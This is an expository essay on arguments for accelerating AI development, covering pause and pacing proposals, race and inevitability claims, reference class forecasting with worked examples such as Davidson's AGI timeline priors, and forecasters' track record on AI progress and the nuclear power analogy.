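# The case for accelerating AI and the historical comparisons behind it

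## What are the arguments for accelerating AI, and what is a reference class?

In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), *acceleration* means deliberately making AI capabilities advance faster than they otherwise would, or refusing measures that would slow them. Its supporters have different reasons. Some worry about patients who will die before a cure arrives, some about China, and some about new bioweapons, while others expect AI to be built whatever anyone decides. Most of them think the matter is urgent and argue from history, citing the atomic bomb, the space race, the printing press and the long record of medicine.

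### Terms and background

Opponents of acceleration mostly ask for a pause or for pacing. A *pause* is a halt to the development of more capable AI, either for a set time or until some condition is met. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on dangerous technologies, has asked for both kinds. Its March 2023 open letter called on laboratories to stop work on anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. Its October 2025 statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public strongly supports it and scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely, according to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026).

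A person can reject both a pause and acceleration and instead favor *pacing*, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, asked companies to take enough time to align their models (roughly, to get them to act as their makers intend) and asked for outside evaluators to confirm that they had. He thinks that even an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the danger. He also thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the risks of strong ones.

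*Transformative AI* is AI that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. *Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. AI could be transformative without being superintelligent, since software no cleverer than a good engineer might still remake an economy if it ran in a billion copies. Accelerationists and pause campaigners mostly agree that AI on this scale is coming, but sceptics doubt it. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that this doubt needs an answer before anyone can sensibly debate whether the effect will be good or bad. They think experts' views on whether such AI is coming depend less on technical knowledge than on beliefs about how technology has changed over the long run.

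The recent debate began online in May 2022, when a pseudonymous Twitter user, Beff Jezos, announced "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, a movement for fast and unrestrained technological growth. The pause letter followed ten months later. In January 2025 President Donald Trump revoked his predecessor's directive on AI oversight, and that July his administration published an AI Action Plan meant to speed up innovation. Some of the developers have since moved toward restraint. Fortune (2026) reported that in late July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI laboratories asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI down if that becomes necessary. Amodei called for an actual slowdown on 12 September, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported him. Trump refused within days, according to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026).

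### The argument in numbered form

Few accelerationists set out their case as a list of premises. Put in order, it runs roughly like this:

1. The situation is pressing.
2. Past technologies or crises of this kind rewarded those who moved fast.
3. Every alternative to acceleration fails or costs more.
4. So people should accelerate AI.

The argument depends mostly on premise 3. If every alternative to acceleration would fail or do more harm, the conclusion follows with little else. The appeals to urgency and history support this premise by suggesting that waiting would be harmful and that speed has helped before. A critic can therefore accept that the situation is desperately urgent and still ask whether a slower course would be better.

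The phrase "of this kind" is also a weakness in the historical premise. The argument's conclusion depends on which past technologies and crises someone chooses to count as the same kind of thing as AI. This is an old problem in forecasting, and it is easier to see in a kitchen example than in one about AI.

### Reference classes and base rates

Suppose a couple has budgeted $20,000 for a new kitchen and wants to know how far over budget the job will go. They could go through the plan item by item (cabinets, wiring, the builder's other commitments) and add an allowance for surprises. Forecasters call this the *inside view*, a prediction from the details and causes of the case itself. Or the couple could take the *outside view* and ask twenty neighbours who have redone a kitchen what they planned to spend and what they paid. Say that fourteen went over budget, and that ten paid at least a quarter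 more than they had planned. The couple would then start from a 70 percent chance of going over budget and an even chance of paying at least $25,000. The twenty kitchens are the *reference class*, the set of past cases to which a forecaster compares a new case to predict its outcome. The 70 percent is the *base rate*, the share of those cases in which the outcome occurred.

There is some reason to distrust the couple's unaided guess, because people can guess far below the usual price. Leighton (2019), in *Homeowners generally underestimating remodeling costs*, reported a survey by the lender Discover Personal Loans in which homeowners put the price of a kitchen remodel at about $10,338. The average was $19,920, according to the home-repair website HomeAdvisor. These figures don't show how often real jobs exceed their budgets, so the couple still needs the neighbours for comparison.

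The example gets slightly harder if the couple's house dates from 1900. Four of the neighbours' houses are that old, and all four jobs ran over, which gives a base rate of 100 percent. But the couple has hired a builder who did five of the newer kitchens, and only one of those ran over, which gives 20 percent. The builder has never worked on an old house, so the class that fits the couple best, old houses renovated by this builder, is empty. The couple could put the chance of an overrun at 70, 100 or 20 percent, and each figure is a correct base rate for its class. The *reference class problem* is that one case belongs to many classes with different base rates, and the data alone do not determine which one to use.

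People disagree about which reference class AI belongs to. It might belong with electricity, as a technology that spreads through the whole economy and changes many kinds of work, or with nuclear weapons, as a source of sudden military advantage. It might also be unlike anything people have built before. There are few cases in any of these groups, and they ended very differently. The choice of comparison can also produce a confident forecast from very little evidence. Fisher and Severini describe how the American historian Henry Adams took the doubling rate of coal extraction as a guide to technology in general and, in 1909, expected progress to approach "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 or sooner.

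### Four reasons for urgency, and the history behind each

*People die while we wait.* In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) points out that 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, many of which a superintelligence might cure. He compares humanity to a heart patient who must choose between a dangerous operation and a condition that will eventually kill them. The historical comparison here is with medicine, where a treatment that arrives a few years late can't help those who have already died. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure only a few years later. Still, people can share this concern without favouring full speed. Amodei now wants a slower pace, and Bostrom, under many of his assumptions, favours developing the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment.

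*A rival will win.* "Whoever wins AI, wins," Trump said in September 2026, with China in mind. His executive order launching the Genesis Mission, a federal programme for AI in science, describes a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project" (Federal Register). His administration's AI Action Plan, excerpted by the think tank CNAS (2025), calls for an American victory in AI "just like we won the space race". Both comparisons assume a contest with a finish line. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) make the same point in *Against racing to AGI* (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as capable as the best humans in every kind of thinking). They argue that the case for racing holds only if AI gives its first owner a decisive advantage over everyone else. Otherwise a country that comes second can catch up, and there is no more a winner or loser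 than in a "GDP race".

*Other dangers are growing.* On this view, technologies other than AI already put the world at risk of catastrophe, and becoming richer and more capable sooner would shorten the period of risk. Leopold Aschenbrenner built an economic model of this idea in 2020. As Bostrom summarises it, humanity is in a "time of perils", advanced enough to make doomsday weapons but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. Faster growth, in this model, can improve the odds of long-run survival even if it raises the risk in the near term. The historical support is that societies tend to spend a larger share of their income on health and safety as they get richer. But the model concerns economic growth in general, so applying it to AI requires the further assumption that AI would bring this growth without adding more danger than the growth removes.

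*AI is coming anyway.* Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue in *The future of AI is already written* that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever it chooses. They wrote it for Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy. They cite the widest range of historical cases. Charles Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886. Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer and Elisha Gray's filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. The Aztecs and the Spanish had been separated for more than 10,000 years, yet both had irrigation, currency, tax officials and standing armies. When governments tried to hold a technology back, as Catholic monarchies did with the printing press, Barnett and colleagues say the attempt failed.

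These historical examples support different arguments for urgency. A new cure benefits patients everywhere, whichever country finds it first, while the atomic bomb rewarded the country that had it. The telephone is some evidence that an invention was due, but not that anyone gained from hurrying. The premise that history "rewarded those who moved fast" therefore means something different in each argument, and evidence for one meaning is not evidence for the others.

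### Good, unavoidable, or the only option

Accelerationists often run together three claims that need separate support.

- Acceleration is *good*: a world in which AI advances faster turns out better than one in which it advances more slowly.
- Acceleration is *unavoidable*: AI will advance that fast whatever anyone chooses.
- Acceleration is the *only option*: people do have a choice, and every other choice fails or costs too much.

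Acceleration could be unavoidable, or the only option, without being good. A hurricane is unavoidable and bad, and an amputation may be a patient's only option even though nobody would want it. Taken strictly, acceleration can't be both unavoidable and the only option, because "unavoidable" means there is no choice, while "the only option" is advice on how to choose. The three claims also need different evidence. Showing that acceleration is good requires comparing outcomes. The claim that it is unavoidable can be challenged with *restraint cases*, episodes in which people could have built or used a valuable technology and held back. Showing that it is the only option requires examining the alternatives and ruling out each one.

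Barnett and colleagues are more careful here than their title suggests. They argue separately that full automation is inevitable and that it is desirable. They call the technology's arrival inevitable but accept that bans and regulations can delay it, so its speed, which is what the dispute is about, is still open to choice. They also end the essay with a job advertisement for engineers who want to "accelerate the inevitable", which makes sense only if the date can move. Their case for hurrying therefore rests on the benefits they expect, including medical cures that could extend billions of lives. This is again the argument about people who die while they wait. Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, reads the essay as advice to join what you cannot beat. That reading fits the essay's tone, but it fits the structure less well because the essay makes a separate case that automation is desirable.

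The founding documents of effective accelerationism are more loosely argued. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) argue from thermodynamics that the universe favours arrangements of matter that capture more energy, and that intelligence and markets are such arrangements. They conclude that people should follow the "will of the universe" and help it along. This infers what ought to happen from what tends to happen, without justifying the step. Iron tends to rust, but that is no reason to let it rust. Jezos has also said that "acceleration is the only option, degrowth is death", which compares acceleration only with a shrinking economy and omits the alternatives people actually propose. AI would keep improving under pacing, and the rest of the economy could still grow during a pause on the most capable systems.

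The race argument is the clearest example of how accelerating AI could be the only option without being a good one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, although both would do better if they both cooperated. If neither country races, each gets 3 points. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Only the order of these numbers matters. A country scores higher by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 2 points each when they could have had 3. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject this picture. They think that agreements, and perhaps carefully designed deterrence, can change what the other side will do, in which case racing is not the only option.

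Fisher and Severini observe that the belief that transformative AI is coming also creates pressure to get there first. They trace this idea to the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge, who argued in 1993 that people would stop at nothing to be the first to build superintelligent machines. A government that accepts Vinge's prediction has a reason to race, and its racing gives its rivals a reason to accept the prediction too. The claim that nobody will hold back therefore depends partly on what governments and companies expect of one another, and those expectations can change.

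## How are past cases turned into a forecast, and when does that go wrong?

Anyone who argues that speed will be beneficial with AI because it was with earlier technologies is forecasting from past cases. Forecasters call the careful way of doing this *reference class forecasting*. They choose a set of finished cases, the reference class, and find both the average and the spread of their results. Then they judge where in that spread the new case probably falls.

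### A textbook and a tramline

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman traced the idea to the 1970s, when he and colleagues at the Hebrew University were writing a high-school textbook on judgement and decision making. He retold the story in a 2023 interview, which the blog Conversable Economist excerpted. Kahneman asked everyone to write down, without conferring, when the group would hand a finished text to the Ministry of Education. All the answers fell between a year and a half and two and a half years. He then asked a curriculum expert in the group how other teams had fared from the same stage. The expert said that about 40 percent had never finished, and that the rest had mostly taken seven to ten years. When Kahneman asked how their own team compared with the others, the expert said it was slightly below average.

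The group now had a class (other curriculum teams), a distribution of that class's results, and its own place in the distribution, a little below the middle. A sensible forecast was a somewhat under 60 percent chance of finishing, and about eight years' work if they did finish. The expert had known the record but still wrote down a guess of around two years. Kahneman "idiotically", as he put it, didn't act on the forecast either.

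Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects at Oxford, made the procedure routine. In 2002 he and his colleagues Mette Skamris Holm and Søren Buhl compared the planned and actual costs of 258 transport projects. On average, rail projects had cost 45 percent more than planned, bridges and tunnels 34 percent more, and roads 20 percent more. His 2006 paper *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* describes how reviewers used such records on a proposed tramline in Edinburgh. The planners had a base estimate of £255 million, which they had raised to £320 million to allow for surprises. The reviewers instead looked at earlier rail projects, half of which had overrun by more than 40 percent and a fifth by more than 57 percent. The base estimate therefore had to be raised to £357 million for an even chance of covering the tramline's cost, and to £400 million for a four-in-five chance.

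The method suits tramlines because dozens of earlier rail projects are finished and have records of both estimated and final costs. They also go over budget for much the same reasons. Planners overlook risks or need a low estimate to win approval, and the planners of the next line face the same temptations. The historical cases that accelerationists cite lack most of these advantages. Nobody has a list of several hundred world-changing technologies that records how hard people pushed each one and what they gained by hurrying.

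### The reference class problem

A forecaster with good records still has to choose which of them to use. The English logician John Venn gave an example in *The Logic of Chance*, first published in 1866. Suppose that living in Madeira harms nine in ten Englishmen but helps nine in ten people with consumption (tuberculosis). Both statistics could be true, but for John Smith, an Englishman with consumption, the first is a reason to avoid Madeira and the second is a reason to go.

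The philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who held that a probability is a frequency within a class, recommended in *The Theory of Probability* using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. For Smith, that means looking for records of consumptive Englishmen in Madeira. But narrowing the class can leave too few cases, as the couple with the old house found.

In *Multitudinous outside views*, Manheim (2020) asks how long Kim Jong Un will live. Male life expectancy in North Korea is 68. Kim's brother died at 46, his father at 70 and his grandfather at 82. Perhaps a better reference class would be dictators, or dictators of small countries, or dictators of small nuclear powers who know that Muammar Gaddafi gave up his weapons programme and was later killed. The last class fits Kim best, but he is its only member, so it provides no past cases to forecast from.

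The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in a 2007 paper, *The reference class problem is your problem too*, that the problem also affects people who don't share Reichenbach's view of probability. Philosophers who define probability as the tendency of a set-up to produce a result have to say which features of the set-up count. Those who define it as the support that evidence gives to a claim have to say which evidence. Those who treat it as a person's degree of belief can avoid the problem only by saying very little about what anyone ought to believe. Once they require beliefs to match known frequencies, they have to say which frequencies.

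Hájek answers that probabilities are always relative to something. Smith has one chance of benefiting given that he is English and another given that he is consumptive, and the two do not conflict. But Hájek accepts that this leaves open whether Smith should board the ship.

In practice, people choose a reference class using what they know about causes. If the sea air acts on the lungs, a doctor would ignore Smith's nationality. Manheim makes the same point about COVID-19. In March 2020 a forecaster could have compared it with all the new infectious diseases of the previous decade, but the useful class was diseases that spread in a similar way, and identifying that class took a model of how epidemics work. So forecasters need some theory to use the outside view, even though it is supposed to free them from theories about the case at hand.

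### Reference class tennis

When two people disagree, this freedom of choice can lead each to name a class of cases that ended the way they expect and to reject the other's. Forecasters call this *reference class tennis*. In 2020, Manheim imagined such an exchange about AI between the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn about superintelligence. Hanson might choose supposedly game-changing technologies that have not yet attracted much investment, which would suggest a modest effect over the next decade. Yudkowsky might choose the evolution of intelligence, sped up to match the recent pace of computers, which would suggest an enormous effect. AI has since attracted much more investment, so it no longer belongs in the class Manheim gave Hanson, and a forecaster who chose that class in 2020 would now have to choose another. People also often choose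 electricity and nuclear weapons in these disputes.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later worked at OpenAI, came to think the phrase "outside view" was making matters worse. Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo "Outside View"*, lists the things he had heard people call the outside view. The list includes reference class forecasting, but also extending a trend line, averaging several methods, deferring to a survey of experts, and feeling that an idea sounds too much like science fiction. He guessed that only about 20 percent of uses involved a reference class. One well-known model of AI timelines appeared on both his "outside view" list and his "inside view" list.

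Kokotajlo objects that people were claiming the authority of the outside view for hunches, when the evidence that it improves forecasts comes from reference classes with real data. He quotes someone who said that forecasters must rely on the outside view because nobody has ever seen an AGI takeoff (a rapid rise in the abilities of human-level AI). Kokotajlo thought this was exactly backwards, because the method works best when there have been many earlier cases. He recommended dropping the phrase "outside view" and naming the method instead, as in "I'm extrapolating a trend", "I'm deferring to the markets", or "this is a wild guess".

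Some readers thought Kokotajlo went too far in proposing that people give up the term "outside view". One pointed out that people also misuse "truth" and "entropy", and nobody proposes giving those words up. Another found the labels "outside view" and "inside view" useful for separating arguments based on patterns from arguments based on mechanisms, provided that nobody assumes the first kind has scientific support. Kokotajlo called the milder advice, to stop and ask what someone means by "outside view", very sensible, but he stood by his stronger proposal.

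Yudkowsky doubted that the ban would help. He predicted that people would say "reference class forecasting" instead and keep picking classes that gave them the answer they wanted. He proposed that an argument should count as an analogy, not an outside view, if the new case differs from the members of the class more than they differ from one another. In the successful experiments, he said, the new case was always the same kind of thing as the earlier ones. For example, people predicted how late they would buy this year's Christmas presents from how late they had bought them in other years. Another reader objected that this is a matter of degree, since even with Christmas presents somebody has to judge that this year is like the others.

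That objection is fair, but Barnett and colleagues' cases of simultaneous invention, aluminium smelting and the telephone, resemble each other much more than either resembles software that might help design its own successor. By Yudkowsky's test, an argument from those cases to AI is an analogy. It can suggest a cause to look for, such as several inventors working from the same published science, but it can't supply a percentage.

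Manheim recommends using many reference classes rather than choosing one. In his interview, Kahneman also advised looking at the statistics for several classes and thinking harder if they disagree. Manheim's readers complained that this left out how to weigh the classes, and one noted that the classes that come to mind are already a biased sample. Manheim replied that a good model of the process matters more than weights. For example, Tesla's shares stood at $1,800 when he wrote but had traded between $200 and $1,000 for 90 percent of the previous year, so past prices were useless as a reference class. But if a share price moves more or less at random from its current level, the relevant history is how far it tends to move, and stock option prices already reflect the market's estimate of that.

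### A worked example: Davidson's forecast of AGI

The most careful attempt to forecast advanced AI from reference classes is *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021) by Tom Davidson, who worked at the foundation Open Philanthropy. Davidson set out to estimate how likely AGI was by 2036, defining it as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more than a human would cost. He considered what someone should have believed in 2021 if they had gone into isolation in 1956, when the field of AI began, and had heard once a year only how much effort had gone into AI research and that nobody had yet built AGI.

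Davidson started from the *rule of succession*, a formula by the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. If you know nothing about the sun except that it has risen on each of the last N mornings, the formula gives the chance of another sunrise as (N + 1)/(N + 2), which is 4/5 after three sunrises. Laplace assumed that sunrise has some fixed daily chance, that every value of this chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the outset, and that each morning's result then changes how likely each value is. Counting two imaginary mornings before the real ones, one with a sunrise and one without, gives the same answer.

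The sunrise calculation can also be applied to years in which nobody builds AGI. By the end of 2020 there had been 64. The chance that the next year also passes without AGI is 65/66, the chance for the year after is 66/67, and so on. When the sixteen fractions up to 2036 are multiplied, most of the terms cancel, leaving 65/81, or about 80 percent. The chance of AGI by 2036 is therefore about 20 percent.

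Davidson rejected this figure because the rule assumes a 50 percent chance of success in the first year. Someone who applied it in 1956 would have given AGI a 91 percent chance of arriving within ten years. Counting in months instead of years would have raised that to 99 percent, even though the research was the same.

His repair was to start from a much lower chance, 1/N, for the first year. In the simplest version of his model, the chance for the next year after n failed years is 1/(N + n), and the chance of success within the next m years is

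m / (N + n + m − 1).

Laplace's rule is the case N = 2, which gives 16/81, the same 20 percent. Davidson's central choice was N = 300, which gives 16/379, or 4.2 percent.

He drew on four reference classes to choose N:

- **Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build.** Davidson listed 11 past successes, which had taken a median of 75 years. He thought this class the most relevant, and drew from it first-year chances of 1/300 on a cautious reading and 1/50 on an optimistic one.
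- **Technologies that fields are trying to build now.** If scientists are working on ten transformative technologies, high odds for each would imply a flood of them within a decade. To avoid that, he capped the chance at 1/100.
- **Technologies that transformed work and society.** He counted two such events in history, which suggested a chance below 1/130.
- **Notable mathematical conjectures.** Mathematicians settle an open one at a rate of about 1 in 170 per year. Davidson had his best data here and thought the class the least relevant.

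He called all four arguments "fairly weak". The choice among them greatly affects the forecast. A first-year chance of 1/50 gives a 12 percent chance of AGI by 2036, while 1/3000, the lowest he thought defensible, gives half a percent. But on this model, sixty years of failure are poor evidence that AGI is far away. If the yearly chance began at 1/300, 64 failures lower it only to 1/364. A person who gives AGI a very low chance by 2036 must therefore, on this model, have thought before the research began that it would take many centuries.

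Far more people work on AI now than in 1970, so Davidson then tried counting each 1 percent rise in total researcher-years, rather than each calendar year, as one attempt. He set the odds so that a field growing at a typical 4.3 percent a year would get the same answer as before. The number of AI papers was growing by about 11 percent a year, which gives AI roughly two and a half times as many attempts per year as a typical field. This is roughly equivalent to 164 years having passed since 1956, with another 41 to pass by 2036. With those numbers, the formula gives a chance of 41/504, or about 8 percent.

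Counting attempts by computation raises the figure again. Each 1 percent rise in the largest amount of computation used to develop an AI system counted as one attempt. The price of computation had fallen by a factor of about 100 billion since 1956, and Davidson expected it to fall by another factor of 100 by 2036. He also expected developers to spend much more on their largest training runs. Many attempts would therefore take place within a few years.

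| What counts as one attempt | Low (1/1000) | Central (1/300) | High (1/100) | High, counting only from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more researcher-years in total | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more computation in the largest training run | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

The top row shows the chance of success in the first calendar year, which Davidson used to calculate the odds in the other two rows. His overall estimate gave each way of counting an initial weight of 30 percent and gave the remaining 10 percent to the possibility that AGI is impossible. He said he set these weights by intuition. The result was an 8 percent chance of AGI by 2036 and a 20 percent chance by 2100. Other inputs he found plausible gave chances from 1 to 18 percent by 2036.

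These numbers are now out of date. Davidson deliberately left out how capable AI systems are. In 2021 he thought this made his near-term figures too high, because the best systems were nowhere near AGI, but by 2026 the same omission makes them too low. His inputs also dated quickly. His conservative assumption was that the largest training run would cost $100 million by 2036, and in 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that GPT-4 had cost more than that.

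More recent forecasts start from measured abilities. The original version of the AI Futures Model, for example, used the *time horizon*, a measure by the evaluation group METR of how long a coding task an AI can complete, in hours of human work. According to the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the model used this to predict when a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AI. The forecasters have since revised the model, and their timelines have become slightly shorter.

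Expert opinion has also moved far from Davidson's numbers. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most members of the institute's panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the median expert gave a 25 percent chance that it happens before 2040 and a 50 percent chance that it happens by 2050. Multiplying the medians gives a rough estimate of 20 percent before 2040. Davidson gave about the same chance by 2100, using a somewhat different definition of AGI.

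### How well have forecasters done on AI?

The institute had earlier run the largest test of such forecasts, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the tournament ran from June to October 2022 and brought together specialists in fields such as AI, biosecurity and nuclear weapons with "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. The 169 participants made forecasts alone and then in teams, and tried to persuade one another. The median superforecaster put the risk of human extinction by 2100 at 1 percent, and the median expert at 6 percent. For extinction caused by AI, the figures were 0.38 percent among superforecasters and 3 percent among AI experts. The gap between the groups hardly narrowed over months of argument, even though there were prizes for good reasoning.

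Nobody can score those forecasts yet, but the participants also answered 172 shorter-range questions, and 38 of those can now be checked. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their answers with what happened. On AI, both groups had expected much less than happened. The table shows the average probability each group gave to the actual outcomes.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
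|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These four surprises all came from the same advance in language models, so a forecaster who missed it would have missed all four. But forecasters had made similar mistakes before. From 2021 to 2023, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt ran contests to predict how fast AI would improve at standard tests. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that superforecasters on the platform Hypermind underestimated progress by the widest margin. Machine learning researchers, unlike the superforecasters, had corrected themselves by the second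 year.

The same forecasters were too hopeful about green technology, so the tournament does not show that they underestimate technology in general. They expected machines to be removing between 0.3 and 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year by 2024, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Neither group, taken individually, beat two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. People who did well on the short-range questions also did not consistently rate the long-range risks higher or lower than others did. The results so far therefore give little reason to prefer either the superforecasters' 0.38 percent or the experts' 3 percent.

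Forecasters did better in a later survey. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports predictions for 2025 from 421 people, most of whom had some experience in AI. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40 percent, and the best score was 40.7 percent. Their forecasts were slightly too high for SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software (88 percent against 80.9), and much too low for Cybench, a set of cybersecurity problems (62 against 82). These forecasters expected fast progress and had to look only one year ahead, which is easier than what the tournament asked. Still, their results suggest that a forecaster can keep up with AI by starting from AI's own recent trend.

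But the median forecaster underestimated revenue, expecting OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be earning a combined $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, when they were actually earning $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. But many respondents had assumed that revenue would double or triple, and even tripling the correct figure of about $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion. Revenue grew almost fivefold. Growth had sped up, so extending the trend at its old rate produced forecasts that were too low.

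The same thing happened with time horizons in spring 2026. When the institute's panel began answering in April, the longest tasks that any AI could complete 80 percent of the time took a human expert 1.5 hours. The median expert expected that figure to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached 3.1 hours.

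Forecasters seem to have been too cautious about mathematics as well. The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. In summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5 percent chance that AI would solve one that year, according to Alexander (2026) in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. He cites this as an example of how they underestimate AI every year. He calls AI a "forecasting anomaly" because techniques that work well in other fields keep producing forecasts of AI progress that are too slow. He reports that AI systems now forecast ordinary events as well as the best humans do, but also underestimate AI. Some of the experts he consulted do not think there is a problem to explain.

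The explanation is partly mathematical. A base rate gives every year the same weight, so it suits a process that behaves the same way from year to year. A trend line does better if the quantity is rising steadily, but it too falls behind if the rise is getting steeper. The forecaster then needs to know what is driving the growth and how long it can last. Davidson took a step towards this by switching from calendar years to computation, which nearly quadrupled his central estimate. But learning what drives the growth means studying AI itself, which is the inside view that reference classes were supposed to replace.

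Forecasters could instead add a margin to every AI prediction because recent ones have been too low. That adjustment also relies on a reference class, a few years of AI forecasts, and it would have made the SWE-bench forecast worse. Those forecasts cover only outcomes that forecasters have scored, such as test results, revenue and dates. Nobody has run a forecasting tournament on whether the countries and companies that hurried a technology ended up better off, or whether everyone else did.

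## Does the good record of past technologies support speeding up AI?

Accelerationists can still point to how well technology has turned out so far. Our World in Data estimates that average life expectancy at birth rose from 32 years in 1900 to 73 in 2023. The share of children who die before the age of five fell from more than four in ten in 1800 to fewer than one in twenty-five today. Vaccines, fertilisers, clean water and electricity brought about much of this improvement, and people feared some of them at first. In 1802 the cartoonist James Gillray drew newly vaccinated Londoners with cows bursting out of their arms and faces. Vaccination later eradicated smallpox, which had killed some 300 million people in the twentieth century alone.

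Accelerationists expect AI to follow the course of earlier technologies. People feared those technologies, but most of the fears were wrong, and life became longer and richer. Accelerationists conclude that the fears about AI are probably wrong too, and that each year of delay is a year without the benefits.

### The optimists' case

The best-known statement of this view is *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published in October 2023. It begins with claims about technology that he considers false, including that it takes jobs and ruins the environment. 404 Media's *Marc Andreesen Manifesto Says AI Regulation Is a Form of Murder* reported his claims that any slowing of AI will cost lives and that deaths are "a form of murder" if an AI that was never built could have prevented them. Fortune's *Marc Andreessen just dropped a ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’*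 (2023) highlighted his vision of 50 billion people settling other planets. The statistician Nate Silver counted about 108 statements in the manifesto and agreed with 84 percent of them, but he objected to accelerationism where human extinction might be at stake.

In their founding notes for effective accelerationism, Beff Jezos and bayeslord support free experiment by citing a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher, that the average fitness of a population rises faster the more its members differ in fitness. They infer that an economy full of competing experiments will find good uses for a new technology sooner than regulators can, because regulators have only crude models of a chaotic system. The New Atlantis also quotes bayeslord supporting work to align AI, which he calls "reliability engineering", though the movement expects people to learn mainly by doing.

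This theory reasonably explains how markets improve products such as bread and telephones. Natural selection improves a population when some members die and others survive, and trial and error likewise requires survivors who can learn from the failure. The theory therefore fits the failure of a single start-up much better than a failure that affects everyone.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, makes a calmer version of the argument in *AI Is Much More Evolutionary Than Revolutionary* (September 2025). It lists half a dozen technologies that changed the whole economy, including electricity, motorised transport and computing. It accepts that they brought pollution, traffic and climate change, but still judges the balance "overwhelmingly positive". ITIF treats AI as the latest step in ninety years of computing, with risks that society can manage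 through evolving rules and practices. Some of its reassurances depend on how capable AI was at the time, such as the claim that nearly every complex field still needs human oversight.

Even at its strongest, this record is more direct evidence for having electricity than for getting it faster. Life expectancy rose while wiring codes, drug trials and driving tests were in place, and we can't tell from the averages whether it would have risen more without them. To show that it would have, accelerationists need cases in which people held a technology back and were worse off as a result, and the case they cite most is nuclear power.

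### Nuclear power

In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls the activists of the 1970s and 1980s who were certain they were saving the world from nuclear power. He argues that they made reactors slow and expensive to build, which forced the world to burn more fossil fuel and caused the kind of harm they meant to prevent.

Estimates of deaths suggest that nuclear power has been much safer than coal and has saved lives overall. Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson estimated in *The Lancet* in 2007 that coal power in Europe causes about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, mostly through air pollution, while nuclear power causes fewer than 0.1. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen (2013) calculated that nuclear power prevented about 1.84 million deaths between 1971 and 2009 by replacing fossil fuels, and caused about 4,900. Peter Lang (2017) estimated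 that up to 9.5 million more lives would have been saved if the industry's early growth and falling costs had continued after the 1960s, but this can't be checked because it assumes decades of growth that didn't happen.

Recent nuclear shutdowns provide firmer evidence, because researchers can compare the years before and after. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha (2019) estimated that Germany's nuclear phase-out was causing about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mainly because coal plants ran more. Japan closed reactors after the 2011 Fukushima accident. Electricity prices then rose, and people used less heating. Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi (2019), in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, estimated that the resulting exposure to cold killed more people than the accident.

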